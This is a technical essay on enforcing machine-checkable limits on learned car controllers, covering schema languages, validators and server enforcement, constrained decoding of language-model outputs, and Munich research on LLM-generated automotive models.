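# Machine-checkable limits on what a learned controller may command in a safety-critical system

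## Learned controllers, their action spaces and the limits a machine can check

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from equations and rules that an engineer wrote out. It may be a neural network that steers a car from camera images, or a language model that adjusts how sharply the car responds. Training is useful where nobody has managed to write good rules by hand, but, as Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) point out in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, the resulting models are often black boxes that people cannot easily verify. In a safety-critical system, where a failure can injure or kill, engineers can therefore put limits around the learned part that an ordinary program can check automatically. Such a limit may be a maximum on one number, or a condition that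 involves the car's speed and whatever is in front of it.

### The control loop

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the parts of the loop in which any controller operates. Sensors measure the system. The controller interprets the measurements, compares them with set points (the values the system should hold) and sends signals to actuators, the devices that move something. Disturbances then push the system away from its set points, the sensors measure the change, and the cycle repeats. In a car, the sensors include cameras and a speedometer, the actuators work the steering, throttle and brakes, a set point might be 100 km/h, and a disturbance might be a hill.

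Two quantities pass around this loop. The state, written x, consists of the facts about the car and its surroundings that determine what happens next, such as speed and distance to an obstacle. The action, written u, is one output of the controller. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, writes a learned controller as u = nn(x), where nn is a neural network that takes a state and returns an action. In practice the controller has only an estimate of the state, which some part of the system has to produce. Wörmann and colleagues divide automated driving into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. A learned controller may handle only control, or it may replace all four stages and compute steering directly from pixels.

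The control period is the time from one action to the next. Because of the delay between sensing and actuation, each command is also based on out-of-date measurements. A car moving at speed v travels vL metres during a delay of L seconds, which is 2 m at 20 m/s with a delay of 0.1 s. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, measured the effect of this delay on a network driving through simulated towns, lengthening the control period along with the delay. At delays up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed about 92 to 100 per cent of its routes. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8 per cent and collided in at least 83 per cent of runs. Each configuration had only twelve runs, so a single run shifts these figures by about eight percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

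### Commands and parameters

The action space is the set of all actions the controller can issue. These actions differ a good deal between systems, and so does the meaning of a limit.

Some learned controllers output actuator commands. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered a vehicle with a small neural network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a far larger network, trained at NVIDIA on about 72 hours of recorded human driving. It takes the image from one front-facing camera and outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The number is zero for straight ahead, negative for left and positive for right. The system runs at 30 frames per second, and no component between the network and the steering replans the car's path.

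Other learned controllers output parameters: settings for a second, conventional controller that issues the actual commands. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, put a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, on board a 2019 Lexus RX450h. A passenger says something like "I feel uncomfortable", and the model outputs six numbers. Three of them are gains for a PID controller, a standard formula that computes acceleration from the speed error e, meaning the gap between the desired and the actual speed:

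acceleration = Kp · e + Ki · (accumulated e) + Kd · (rate of change of e)

A larger Kp gives a sharper response to the same error. The other three numbers are weights for a model predictive controller (MPC), which predicts the car's motion a short way ahead and chooses the steering at each step by solving an optimisation problem. The weights set how heavily the controller penalises sideways error, heading error and control effort. The vision-language model takes 1.6 seconds on average to answer, which would be far too slow for the steering loop itself, given what Weng and Yun saw at a fifth of a second. The two conventional controllers run that loop, and the vision-language model only retunes them.

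Limiting a parameter therefore does not by itself limit what the car does. Suppose a rule caps Kp at 0.5 per second. With a speed error of 4 m/s, the first term of the formula is at most 2 m/s², which is gentle. With an error of 20 m/s, it can reach 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. A bound on acceleration has to be applied after the PID controller.

The MPC case looks better when the learned part changes only cost weights that do not affect the optimisation problem's constraints on states and controls. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues, 2026) relies on this separation in simulated racing, where a neural network varies the weights while the vehicle model and the constraints stay fixed. In an earlier system, described in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model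 Predictive Control* (Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz, 2024), the weights selected by the learned part included the penalties for violating a constraint, so the constraints themselves were soft.

Highway-env, a widely available driving simulator documented in Farama Foundation's *Actions*, offers both kinds of action. In one mode, the learned controller directly sets the acceleration, by default between -5 and +5 m/s², and the steering angle, by default within 45 degrees either way. In another, it picks one of five actions (lane left, lane right, faster, slower, idle). This choice determines a target lane and a target speed, and built-in controllers set the steering and acceleration to follow them.

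### Fixed limits, state-dependent limits and behavioural testing

A fixed limit is the same in every state. It is a set U of permitted actions, and a check tests whether an action u is in U. The acceleration range in highway-env is a fixed limit on a command.

For parameters, the two Zarrouki papers show two ways of building one. The 2026 system gives each weight a lowest and a highest value, θmin and θmax, and passes the network's raw output q through a squashing function:

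θ = ½(θmax − θmin) · tanh(q) + ½(θmax + θmin)

Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the weight θ stays within its range for any value of q. The 2024 system is stricter. Its U is a list of predefined weight sets (26 in the racetrack run that the paper illustrates), and the learned agent outputs only the number of an entry. An optimisation procedure tested candidate sets beforehand and discarded any that violated the MPC's constraints or let the car deviate too far sideways. The paper claims that even an untrained agent "guarantees a safe and optimal performance", but this overstates the evidence, because each trial used a single weight set throughout and the agent switches between sets.

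A state-dependent limit changes with the situation. It is written U(x), the subset of U permitted in state x. Other papers use different notation for the same set. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) defines a feasible subset of the action space for each state, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a function that takes a state and returns a set of provably safe actions. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018) gives the example of a car that may not accelerate beyond a given rate if another vehicle is less than a given distance ahead. Similarly, highway-env removes the lane change from the available actions when the car is already at the edge of the road.

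An explicit U(x) can still be wrong. In the 2018 paper, a neural network is trained to estimate the constraints from good and bad demonstrations, so they are only as good as that network. A stronger version relies on a proof about a safe set, which is a set of states where there is always a permitted action that keeps the system inside the set. If the car starts in the safe set and every action comes from a U(x) that keeps it there, the car stays out of harm for as long as the model behind the proof holds.

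Behavioural testing means running the controller in simulation, on a track or on the road and counting what goes wrong, but it forbids no action. Bojarski and colleagues first tested their controller in simulation, on about three hours and 100 miles of recorded routes. They counted an intervention whenever the car drifted more than a metre from the lane centre, deducted six seconds for each, and reported the remaining share of the time as "autonomy". Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give 90 per cent. On the road, they measured the fraction of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns. It was about 98 per cent on a typical drive, and the car also drove ten miles of motorway with no intervention. If each intervention on the road also counted as six seconds, 98 per cent would mean a human taking the wheel about twelve times an hour. Applying the 98 per cent figure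 to other roads would require a further argument.

### What makes a limit machine-checkable

A limit that a machine can check needs a decidable rule, inputs the checker can read, and a place in the system where the check happens.

A rule such as "accelerate by at most 2 m/s²" is decidable, unlike "drive considerately", because a program can always work out in finite time whether a given action satisfies it. Some rules are harder to classify. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 review of formal proofs for self-driving cars and similar machines, Fulton and Platzer model a car that may accelerate or brake on a straight line, with a reaction time T and a stationary obstacle ahead, and want to prove that it never reaches the obstacle. No algorithm can settle questions of this kind for arbitrary control programs, so people construct the proof in advance, partly by hand, with a theorem prover (a program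 that checks every step of the argument). A second tool then converts the proven model into a formula of ordinary arithmetic. At run time, a program only has to put in the current numbers and check whether an inequality holds. Mitsch notes that such formulas contain no "for all" or "there exists", which makes them quick to evaluate, and speed matters when an answer is due every control period.

The checker also needs a value for every quantity in the rule. Fulton and Platzer's inequality uses the car's position and speed, the obstacle's position, the reaction time, the braking power and a bound on disturbances. A sensor can supply the speed, but braking power is harder to obtain. Wörmann and colleagues note that a wet road lengthens the braking distance. A checker that has no measure of wetness will keep using the constant an engineer entered.

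The enforcement point is the place where the check happens and beyond which no unchecked action can pass. In highway-env it is the step that clips an action to its range, and in the 2026 racing system it is the tanh at the end of the network. Without an enforcement point, a limit can only be used to evaluate a model's output. Cui and colleagues, for instance, define a minimum and a maximum for their controller parameters and use them to score the model's answers, giving zero to any value outside the range. This is a sensible way to grade a model, but it doesn't stop an out-of-range value from reaching the controller.

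### A braking example and four views

A small braking problem illustrates these choices. It is simpler than Fulton and Platzer's because it has no disturbances. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle 45 m ahead. The learned controller outputs an acceleration every 0.5 s, and the car holds that value until the next one arrives. The data model, which is the machine-readable description of the permitted messages and the rules between their elements, allows accelerations from -6 to +2 m/s². The state is x = (20 m/s, 45 m), and the fixed limit is U = {a : -6 ≤ a ≤ +2}, with a in m/s².

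Engineers give four different answers when asked where the assurance that this car stops in time should come from.

One view is that the limits belong in the data model. A shared description, written in a schema language, would state the permitted ranges and the relations between fields. People could inspect this description, and every message would have to satisfy it before anything acted on the message.

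Others would assure safety with a run-time check against the current state. A safety filter sits between the controller and the actuators and recomputes U(x), the set of allowed actions in state x, in every control period. It replaces any action outside that set, if necessary by handing over to a simpler, trusted fallback controller.

A third group builds the network so that it cannot produce a forbidden output, or proves before deployment that its outputs stay within bounds over whole regions of input. Both approaches reduce the need to catch errors during the drive.

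Advocates of behavioural testing judge the controller by how the whole car behaves. They run the car through many situations, including ones like this obstacle at 45 m, and count how often it fails to stop.

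## The case for writing limits into the data model

NVIDIA's steering network outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. To prevent it from commanding a turn tighter than five metres, an engineer can specify in one line that the number must lie between −0.2 and +0.2. A program can then check every output against these bounds before the steering receives it, and nobody has to understand how the network produced the number. The check works the same way whether the network is good, bad, or tampered with by an attacker.

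The strongest argument for putting limits in the data model is that a comparison against those limits covers every output the network could produce, including its responses to images nobody thought to test. If NVIDIA retrained the network, somebody would have to measure the 98 per cent autonomy figure again, but the bounds of ±0.2 would still apply, as they would if a language model replaced the network.

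The limit is also easy to review because it sits in a text file that a steering engineer can read and object to without knowing any machine learning. Version control records who changed which number and when. Checking a command against the limit takes two comparisons, which run in far less than a microsecond, while the control period is usually tens of milliseconds.

How far this argument goes depends on what a schema language can express, and the languages differ a lot.

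### Types, ranges, allowed values and required fields

The simplest rule gives a field a type and a range. COVESA, an alliance of car makers and suppliers, maintains the Vehicle Signal Specification (VSS), which is a syntax and a catalogue for the signals in a car. COVESA's *Value Restrictions* defines three keywords that restrict a value: `min`, `max` and `allowed`. An entry for the car in the braking example could look like this:

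```
Acceleration.Target:
  type: actuator
  datatype: float
  unit: m/s^2
  min: -6
  max: 2
```

Other languages state the same rule in their own notation. JSON Schema describes messages in JSON, the text format of most web services. OMG IDL describes the interfaces between programs and is common in robotics. ASN.1 comes from telecommunications and also describes the radio messages that vehicles exchange. In that order:

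```
"a": { "type": "number", "minimum": -6, "maximum": 2 }

@range(min = -6.0, max = 2.0) double a;

Accel ::= INTEGER (-60..20)   -- tenths of a m/s^2
```

An enumeration lists the permitted values. The VSS entry for steering wheel position has `allowed: ['FRONT_LEFT', 'FRONT_RIGHT']`, and COVESA expects an implementation to treat anything else as an error. An enumeration is most useful when someone has examined each value beforehand, as Zarrouki and colleagues did with their predefined sets of controller weights.

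A schema can also demand that certain fields are present. In JSON Schema:

```
"required": ["k", "T"],
"additionalProperties": false
```

The first line matters because a receiver usually fills a missing field with a default or the previous value, and either may be wrong for the rest of the message. The second line makes the validator reject unknown fields. Without it, a misspelt optional field passes the check and the receiver ignores it.

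### When a range only describes the encoding

Many declared ranges have nothing to do with safety. Most of the control units in a car communicate over a CAN bus, and a signal database lists where each signal sits in a message and how to convert its bits into a physical value. Automotive Grade Linux's *The CAN signal specification for the AGL virtual car* contains an entry for vehicle speed. In DBC, the usual file format for such databases, it would read:

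```
SG_ PT_VehicleSpeed : 7|15@0+ (0.015625,0) [0|511.984375] "km/h"
```

The signal has 15 bits, so its largest raw value is 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767. Each unit stands for 0.015625 km/h, and 32,767 × 0.015625 = 511.984375. The declared maximum of about 512 km/h therefore comes from the number of bits and the factor, not from any judgment about how fast the car can or should go. The maximum engine speed in the same file, 16,383.75 rpm, is the largest 16-bit number divided by four.

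The gear signal has three bits and a declared range of 0 to 7. According to Automotive Grade Linux, 1 to 5 stand for gear positions, 6 and 7 are reserved, and 0 means "invalid". A check against the declared range would accept all eight values. The ASN.1 dictionary for vehicle messages from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a similar problem. A field for position accuracy holds centimetres, except that 4,094 means "out of range" and 4,095 means "unavailable". Both are legal values, and a program that reads 4,095 as a length gets an accuracy of about 41 metres.

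Speed and accuracy are measurements, so a loose range on them doesn't command anything, but actuator signals can have loose ranges too. Eclipse Leda's *Steering*, from an open-source project for vehicle software, documents a VSS signal called RackPositionTarget. It requests a position for the steering rack, the bar that turns the front wheels by sliding left or right. The signal is in millimetres and has type int16, a signed 16-bit integer, with no `min` or `max`. Under COVESA's rules, a missing bound defaults to the limit of the data type, and COVESA's *data types* gives the range of int16 as −32,768 to 32,767. On a car perhaps two metres wide, a request to slide the rack almost 33 metres to the left is therefore in range.

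VSS lets authors leave out the bounds, so this entry breaks no rule. A validator that enforced it would accept any integer that fits in the field. The safe range has to come from elsewhere, such as the length of the rack, the strength of the tyres or the speed at which the car rolls over. A simple script could at least find the worst cases by listing every actuator whose declared range equals the range of its data type.

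### A gain and a period

Good ranges on individual fields can still permit a bad combination. Suppose a learned controller sets two parameters of a conventional controller that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. One is the gain k, in units of 1/s, and the other is the control period T, in seconds. Let x be the sideways error in metres. The conventional controller measures x, commands a sideways speed of −kx and holds it for T seconds. The car moves by −kxT in that time, so the next error is

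x' = x − kTx = (1 − kT)x

Each period multiplies the error by 1 − kT. The error shrinks if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, that is, if 0 < kT < 2.

Suppose the schema allows k in [0, 5] and T in [0.1, 0.5]. With k = 5 and T = 0.1, the factor is 0.5, so the error halves every tenth of a second. With k = 1 and T = 0.5, the factor is also 0.5. But k = 5 and T = 0.5, which are both in range, give a factor of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. An error of 1 m then becomes −1.5 m, then 2.25 m, then −3.4 m, as the car swings from one side to the other. After ten periods (five seconds), the formula gives an error of nearly 58 m.

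The rule 0 < kT < 2 excludes this pair, but it involves a product of two fields, which many schema languages cannot express. The Object Constraint Language (OCL), a companion to the UML modelling language, states it almost as one would on paper:

```
context GainSetting
inv: self.k * self.T > 0 and self.k * self.T < 2
```

YANG, a language for the configuration of network equipment, attaches conditions to the data with the keyword `must`:

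```
must "k * T > 0 and k * T < 2" {
  error-message "k*T must lie between 0 and 2";
}
```

SHACL checks data that takes the form of a graph. Its core vocabulary can demand that one property be less than another, but it has no multiplication. Its SPARQL extension, which adds a full query language, can do the job. The author writes a query that searches for violations, with this condition at its centre:

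```
FILTER (?k * ?T <= 0 || ?k * ?T >= 2)
```

The table lists the keyword or mechanism in each language.

| Language | Range of one field | Permitted values | Required field | 0 < kT < 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN database (DBC) | `[min\|max]` | names for codes only | fixed message layout | no |
| VSS | `min`, `max` | `allowed` | no, one entry per signal | no |
| OMG IDL | `@range` | `enum` | unless `@optional` | no |
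| ASN.1 | `(0..500)` | `ENUMERATED` | unless `OPTIONAL` | only as a comment |
| JSON Schema | `minimum`, `maximum` | `enum` | `required` | only approximately |
| SHACL | `sh:minInclusive`, `sh:maxInclusive` | `sh:in` | `sh:minCount 1` | with SPARQL |
| YANG | `range` | `enumeration` | `mandatory` | `must` |
| OCL | invariant | enumeration type | multiplicity or invariant | invariant |

One option for a team tied to one of the simpler languages is to lower the maximum of k to just under 4, which removes a fifth of k's range. Since T never exceeds 0.5, kT then stays below 2 for every pair of values. The minimum of k also has to be above zero, because the error never shrinks when k = 0.

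JSON Schema offers a less wasteful approximation, because it can combine conditions on separate fields:

```
"anyOf": [
  { "properties": { "T": { "exclusiveMaximum": 0.4 } } },
  { "properties": { "k": { "exclusiveMaximum": 4 } } }
]
```

If T is below 0.4, then kT is below 5 × 0.4 = 2. If k is below 4, then kT is below 4 × 0.5 = 2. Any message that satisfies either condition therefore keeps kT below 2. The pair k = 4.5 and T = 0.42 satisfies neither and is rejected, although its product is only 1.89. This version rejects 5 per cent of the whole rectangle of settings, compared with about 2.7 per cent for the exact rule, which seems a small loss.

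The limit of 2 came from a model of the car, and no schema language can check whether that model is right. If each measurement arrives one period late, the next error becomes the current error x minus kT times the previous error, and the loop is stable only for 0 < kT < 1. A setting with kT = 1.5 would then pass the rule but make the car swing wider and wider.

### How a validator evaluates a message

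A validator is a program that checks whether a message obeys a given schema. Suppose the message is `{"k": 5, "T": 0.5}`. A parser first turns the characters into fields, and rejects the message if it is not valid JSON. The validator then checks that k and T are present, are numbers and lie within their ranges. This message passes those checks, so the validator evaluates the rule across the fields by multiplying k by T, gets 2.5, and reports a violation. This rule comes last because k and T can't be multiplied unless both exist and are numbers.

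The check only reports whether a message passes. Other code has to withhold a message that fails, and only the check and that code together form an enforcement point.

Two range checks that agree on every ordinary number can treat NaN differently. NaN ("not a number") is a special value in binary floating-point formats that can result from dividing zero by zero. Comparing it with any number using <, >, ≤ or ≥ gives false. A check that refuses a value if it is below −6 or above 2 therefore lets NaN through, while a check that accepts a value only if it is at least −6 and at most 2 stops it. JSON has no NaN, so the problem arises only with binary messages or after a conversion.

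Vehicle signals can need two rounds of validation. Programs read and write VSS signals through a protocol called the Vehicle Information Service Specification (VISS). W3C's *VISS version 2* (2024) is a discontinued draft, and COVESA now continues the protocol. Under COVESA's *VISSv3.2 Core*, every simple value travels as a string, so an acceleration of 2 arrives as `"2"`. A JSON schema for the message can confirm that the value is a string, but `"900"` passes the same check. To check the range, the server has to look up the signal in its catalogue, convert the string into a number and compare it with `min` and `max`. COVESA's *VISSv3.2 Transport* uses the error `bad_request` for a violation of the JSON schema and `invalid_data` for a violation of a rule attached to the signal.

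If k and T sit in a configuration file that nobody can change after release, they can be checked once before release instead of while the car is driving. This design-time check can take as long as necessary, and it can also examine the catalogue itself. AUTOSAR's *Technical Report on VSS Representation* (2025) describes how to import a VSS catalogue into the modelling format of AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises software for cars. A tool could look for missing bounds during the import. It could also multiply the declared ranges of k and T, find that the product reaches 2.5, and warn the engineers before any message is sent.

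A learned controller that changes the parameters during the drive, like the vision-language model in Cui and colleagues' Lexus, needs a run-time check of each message. A rule that covers several fields can't always be checked from the message alone. For example, if the current setting is k = 2 and T = 0.3, and a message sets only T to 0.5, the validator has to combine the new T with the stored k before it evaluates their product. YANG does this by applying its `must` conditions on configuration to the whole configuration that would result from the change.

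Even this fails if two programs write at the same time. One sets k to 5, and the server accepts it because the product with the old T is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The other sets T to 0.5, and the server accepts it because the product with the old k is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The car ends up with k = 5 and T = 0.5, a product of 2.5 that neither check tested. COVESA warns that servers may allow this, since lost updates and "dirty reads" can occur when clients use several connections. VISS version 3.2 allows one request to write several signals, so a client can send k and T together. To rule out the race, the server must also finish checking and storing one request before it starts the next.

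### Whether vehicle signal servers enforce declared ranges

Whether servers refuse values outside a declared range varies, and the specifications differ in how firmly they demand it.

AUTOSAR provides the clearest example. Its Automotive API Gateway is a component through which outside programs reach a car's signals. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Automotive API Gateway* (2025) states that the gateway "shall enforce the restrictions defined for the VSS datatypes". AUTOSAR's *Specification of Automotive API Gateway* (2024) turns this into conditions a programmer can implement. A value violates the restrictions if it is outside the range of its data type, below `min`, above `max` or not in the `allowed` list. Similar conditions apply to text and array length. If a client tries to write a value that violates the restrictions, the gateway must return an `invalid_data` error. The client also gets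 an error when it tries to read a value if the car itself has supplied one outside the range.

Two details weaken this as evidence of a safety mechanism. The specification marks each of these items as a draft, and AUTOSAR justifies the requirement as compliance with the external interface, so that clients can access data. The requirement is therefore meant to make programs work together. Anyone using it as a safety limit has to supply safe numbers and an argument that the gateway is reliable enough for that purpose.

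COVESA's own protocol is vaguer. It requires an error if data is "represented incorrectly", which could cover a value of 900 or could refer only to its format. The companion document on transport gives "Data value outside limit" as a possible error text, but its table of expected server responses to common error scenarios includes a wrong data type and omits a value outside the range. COVESA's *VISSv3 Feedback 3*, an undated comparison of VISS 3.0 with the AUTOSAR gateway, says that implementers have to guess when to send which error, and that the core document is "not very explicit" about written values that violate their restrictions.

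VSS, the signal catalogue, does not fill this gap. COVESA's *VSS Meeting Topics and Meeting Notes* records that a participant at a March 2026 meeting thought VSS leaves error handling to the interface programs use to access the signals, and agreed to check. If so, VSS leaves error handling to VISS, which leaves much of it to whoever writes the server.

The KUKSA Databroker is an open-source server for VSS signals. According to Eclipse KUKSA, programs called data providers send it sensor readings and forward actuator values from it to the vehicle, so the databroker would be a useful place for a range check. Eclipse Leda's documentation shows a user setting RackPositionTarget to 0 through this databroker and receiving "OK". Any sensible range would include 0, so the example doesn't show what would happen with 32,000. Before relying on the limit, an engineer should send a value outside it and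 check what reaches the actuator.

Run-time enforcement of limits is ordinary in industrial machinery. Prodrive Technologies' *Exception* documents an error that a motion-control product raises when a program tries to write an out-of-bounds value to a signal. The one exemption is each signal's special "invalid" value, which is accepted even though it lies outside the bounds, so whatever receives the signal must be able to handle it. *Decoding the Error Code*, from the electric-drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, lists an error for a parameter outside its permitted range and suggests, as one remedy, checking whether newer firmware has extended the range. The same message may therefore be legal on one drive and illegal on another, so a reviewer has to know which version of the limits is in force.

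### The exact guarantee

Let U be the set of actions that satisfy every rule in the data model. The guarantee is then:

Every action that passes the enforcement point lies in U, provided that the validator is correct and that nothing can bypass it.

A correct validator implements the rules as intended, including awkward cases such as NaN, and reads each message the same way as the component that later acts on it. This is a realistic goal because the validator is much smaller than a neural network, but the server around it may not be small. *Eclipse KUKSA audit* (Aumaitre, Houal and colleagues, 2024), carried out for the security company Quarkslab, examined version 0.4.1 of the KUKSA databroker and found that any user could crash it. The weakness was in the subscription handler, which contained a complete SQL parser. The auditors thought this was far more than the task needed and suggested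 a small purpose-built language.

Such a crash does not violate the guarantee that no action outside U passes. If the databroker also runs the range check, no action passes at all while it is down. However, the car stops receiving commands, and another part of the system has to handle that.

Aumaitre and colleagues also found that old values could overwrite recent ones in the databroker, because it did not compare timestamps before an update. An acceleration of 1.5 m/s² that was sensible three seconds ago may no longer be sensible, but it is still in U. The guarantee covers each action separately, regardless of when or in what order the actions arrive. For the same reason, the bounds of ±0.2 on NVIDIA's steering output would permit a switch between full left and full right on every frame, thirty times a second. A schema can limit the change between consecutive commands only if the message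 also contains the previous command or the validator stores it.

Whether a check can be bypassed depends on the layout of the whole system. A range check in a databroker doesn't stop a program from writing directly to the CAN bus, or protect a value from later changes. AUTOSAR's gateway, for example, has to support converting a signal to a different unit inside the vehicle, and a mistake in that conversion could turn a permitted value into a forbidden one. Both problems are reasons to enforce limits as close to the actuator as possible.

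The guarantee also covers only the command. COVESA notes that a success response to a write does not mean that the actuator has reached the requested value or ever will. In the braking example, a correct validator that nothing can bypass blocks every request below −6 or above +2 m/s², but it always allows a request for +2 m/s², even with the obstacle 45 m ahead.

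## Language models that issue commands or settings in a fixed format

Constrained decoding enforces a format while a language model is writing a message, whereas a validator can only refuse a bad message after it is written. The model writes its output as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word fragment, a digit or a bracket. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler draws one. Before each draw, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format.

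Constrained decoding is different from describing the format in the prompt. *Improve Your Schema*, a guide from the software vendor dottxt, contrasts a field description, "Must be a valid business email", with a pattern that the text has to match. A model may not follow the description, but a decoder that enforces the pattern prevents it from producing text that doesn't match. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes constrained decoding from both putting a schema in the prompt and checking the finished text.

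### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a language model sets the brakes through one field, a whole percentage of full braking:

```
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "brake": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 } },
  "required": ["brake"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
```

A compiler first turns this schema into a grammar or an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for what may come next in each. Ma and colleagues name XGrammar as one program that does this. Leaving aside spaces and unusual spellings such as 1e1, the output has to begin with `{"brake":` and the number then follows these rules:

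| Digits so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| none | any digit |
| 0 | closing bracket |
| 1 to 9 | any digit or closing bracket |
| 10 | 0 or closing bracket |
| 11 to 99 | closing bracket |
| 100 | closing bracket |

At each step, the decoder works out which tokens the automaton would accept from its current state. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

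p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

The sampler draws from p′, the automaton moves to its next state, and the cycle repeats until the object is complete.

If the grammar matches the schema and the model finishes, the output conforms to the schema, whatever the input.

The model's output may be cut off, because servers usually cap the number of tokens. If the cap falls after `{"brake": 8`, the text is not valid JSON and the receiver should discard it. If the full value would have been 80, a lenient parser that adds the missing brace would turn it into 8. Long free-text fields make truncation more likely, which is one reason to follow dottxt's advice to set a maximum length for strings and arrays.

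The grammar may also be weaker than the schema. Decoders enforce only the schema features they support, so one that ignores `maximum` would allow 120. A rule that JSON Schema cannot express exactly, such as 0 < kT < 2 from the lane-keeping example, is left out of the grammar. It therefore makes sense to run an ordinary validator after the decoder.

### A valid command that brakes too little

In the earlier example, the car travels at 20 m/s with an obstacle 45 m ahead, and 100 per cent braking slows it at 6 m/s². Without a mask, the model in this example would write a braking percentage of 120 with probability 0.60, 80 with probability 0.39 and 12 with probability 0.01. Each digit is a separate token.

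The first digit is then 1 with probability 0.61 and 8 with probability 0.39, and the mask allows both. After a 1, the next digit is always 2. After 12, the model gives the digit 0 a probability of about 0.98, but 120 is above the maximum, so the mask removes the 0. Only the closing bracket remains, so the output is 12.

The decoder therefore produces 12 in 61 per cent of runs, although the model would have written it in 1 per cent without the constraint. Discarding invalid outputs instead would have given 12 in 2.5 per cent of the remaining cases (0.01/0.40) and 80 in the other 97.5 per cent. Ma and colleagues, citing earlier work on "grammar-aligned" decoding, note that masking and rescaling one token at a time usually changes the relative probabilities of the complete valid outputs.

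Braking at 80 per cent stops the car in 20² / (2 × 4.8) ≈ 42 m. At 12 per cent, it would need 278 m and would hit the obstacle at about 18 m/s.

The masked output, 12, passes every format check, whereas without the mask a validator would have rejected 120 and alerted the rest of the system to the error. Requiring a string of exactly three digits from "000" to "100" would help, because a first digit of 1 could then only lead to 100. The mistaken 120 would become full braking, assuming the model is still most likely to output 1 first in the new format. A vocabulary in which 120 is a single token would also help, because the mask would remove it at the start. The decoder could also report how much probability it removed at each step, and a loss of 98 per cent would be a good reason to hand over to a fallback controller.

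Values can be wrong even when the mask did not cause the error. Ma and colleagues give the example of a task in which a piece of car software must run every 10 ms. A file with a period of 20 ms has the right structure and valid references but still fails the task. *LLM-Based Approach for Enhancing Maintainability of Automotive Architectures* (Petrovic, Mazur and Knoll, 2025) describes two programs that exchange a steering rate. Both use the same number type, but their documentation may define the positive direction as clockwise in one and anticlockwise in the other. A range check that is symmetric around zero would miss this mismatch, because it accepts the same rates in both directions.

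### Valid models and correct models in the Munich work

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have measured how far validity and correctness can differ in car software. Their language models mostly write engineering files rather than live commands. *GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole chain, from written requirements through formal models and simulated tests to code on a test bench. An error in an early file can therefore end up in the code that brakes the car.

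Petrovic and Knoll (2026) summarise the results in *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*. One comes from *LLM-enabled Instance Model Generation* (Pan, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models a system description in English and a metamodel, which defines the permitted kinds of component, their attributes and their relations. The models had to produce a matching description in XMI, a verbose and deeply nested file format.

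In one method, the language model wrote XMI directly. In the other, it wrote a flat JSON list in which each object had an identifier, a type, attributes and links, and an ordinary program (the compiler) converted the list into XMI. Of the 26 cases, two served as examples in the prompt and 24 as the test.

| Model | Valid, direct | Valid, direct after manual repair | Valid, with compiler | Semantic accuracy, with compiler |
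|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| o1-preview | 8% | 46% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 46% | 100% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 60% |

The 2026 summary by Petrovic and Knoll misreports one of these results, giving 0–20 per cent as the validity of direct generation "even after manual repair". In the original paper, that is the range before repair, and fixing the schema declarations by hand raised it to 4–59 per cent. The compiler still does much better than direct generation, but by less than the summary suggests.

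The 100 per cent validity comes from the compiler, which skips any object whose type is not in the metamodel and logs the mismatch for an engineer to read. A missing component therefore doesn't make the file invalid, but it does lower semantic accuracy, which is the number of elements in both the generated and the reference model divided by the number in either. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o have the same validity, but their accuracy differs by 33 percentage points. GPT-4o's 93 per cent accuracy is an average over files, so it does not give the share of files that were entirely right.

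Pan and colleagues put a JSON template in the prompt instead of using constrained decoding. They avoided a formal schema because they expected it to make the task harder for the model. Ma and colleagues combined masks with later checks, and let an ordinary program fill in values that the task already states, such as the 10 ms. They ran 20 tasks in AUTOSAR's modelling format three times each, and all 60 runs passed checks against the original task. On their railway tasks, 23 of 72 runs met the strict criterion at first, and 51 did after the model repaired its output using the validators' error messages. Each repair also has to pass the original task's checks, since a model could otherwise remove an error by deleting the component that contains it.

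### When the model writes the rules

A language model can also write the limits themselves. Petrovic and Knoll describe a version of Llama 3 8B that their group fine-tuned on 369 pairs of English requirements and OCL rules, drawn from 52 metamodels. Large metamodels do not fit into the prompt, so *Optimizing Retrieval Augmented Generation for Object Constraint Language* (2025) adds a step that retrieves the parts relevant to each requirement.

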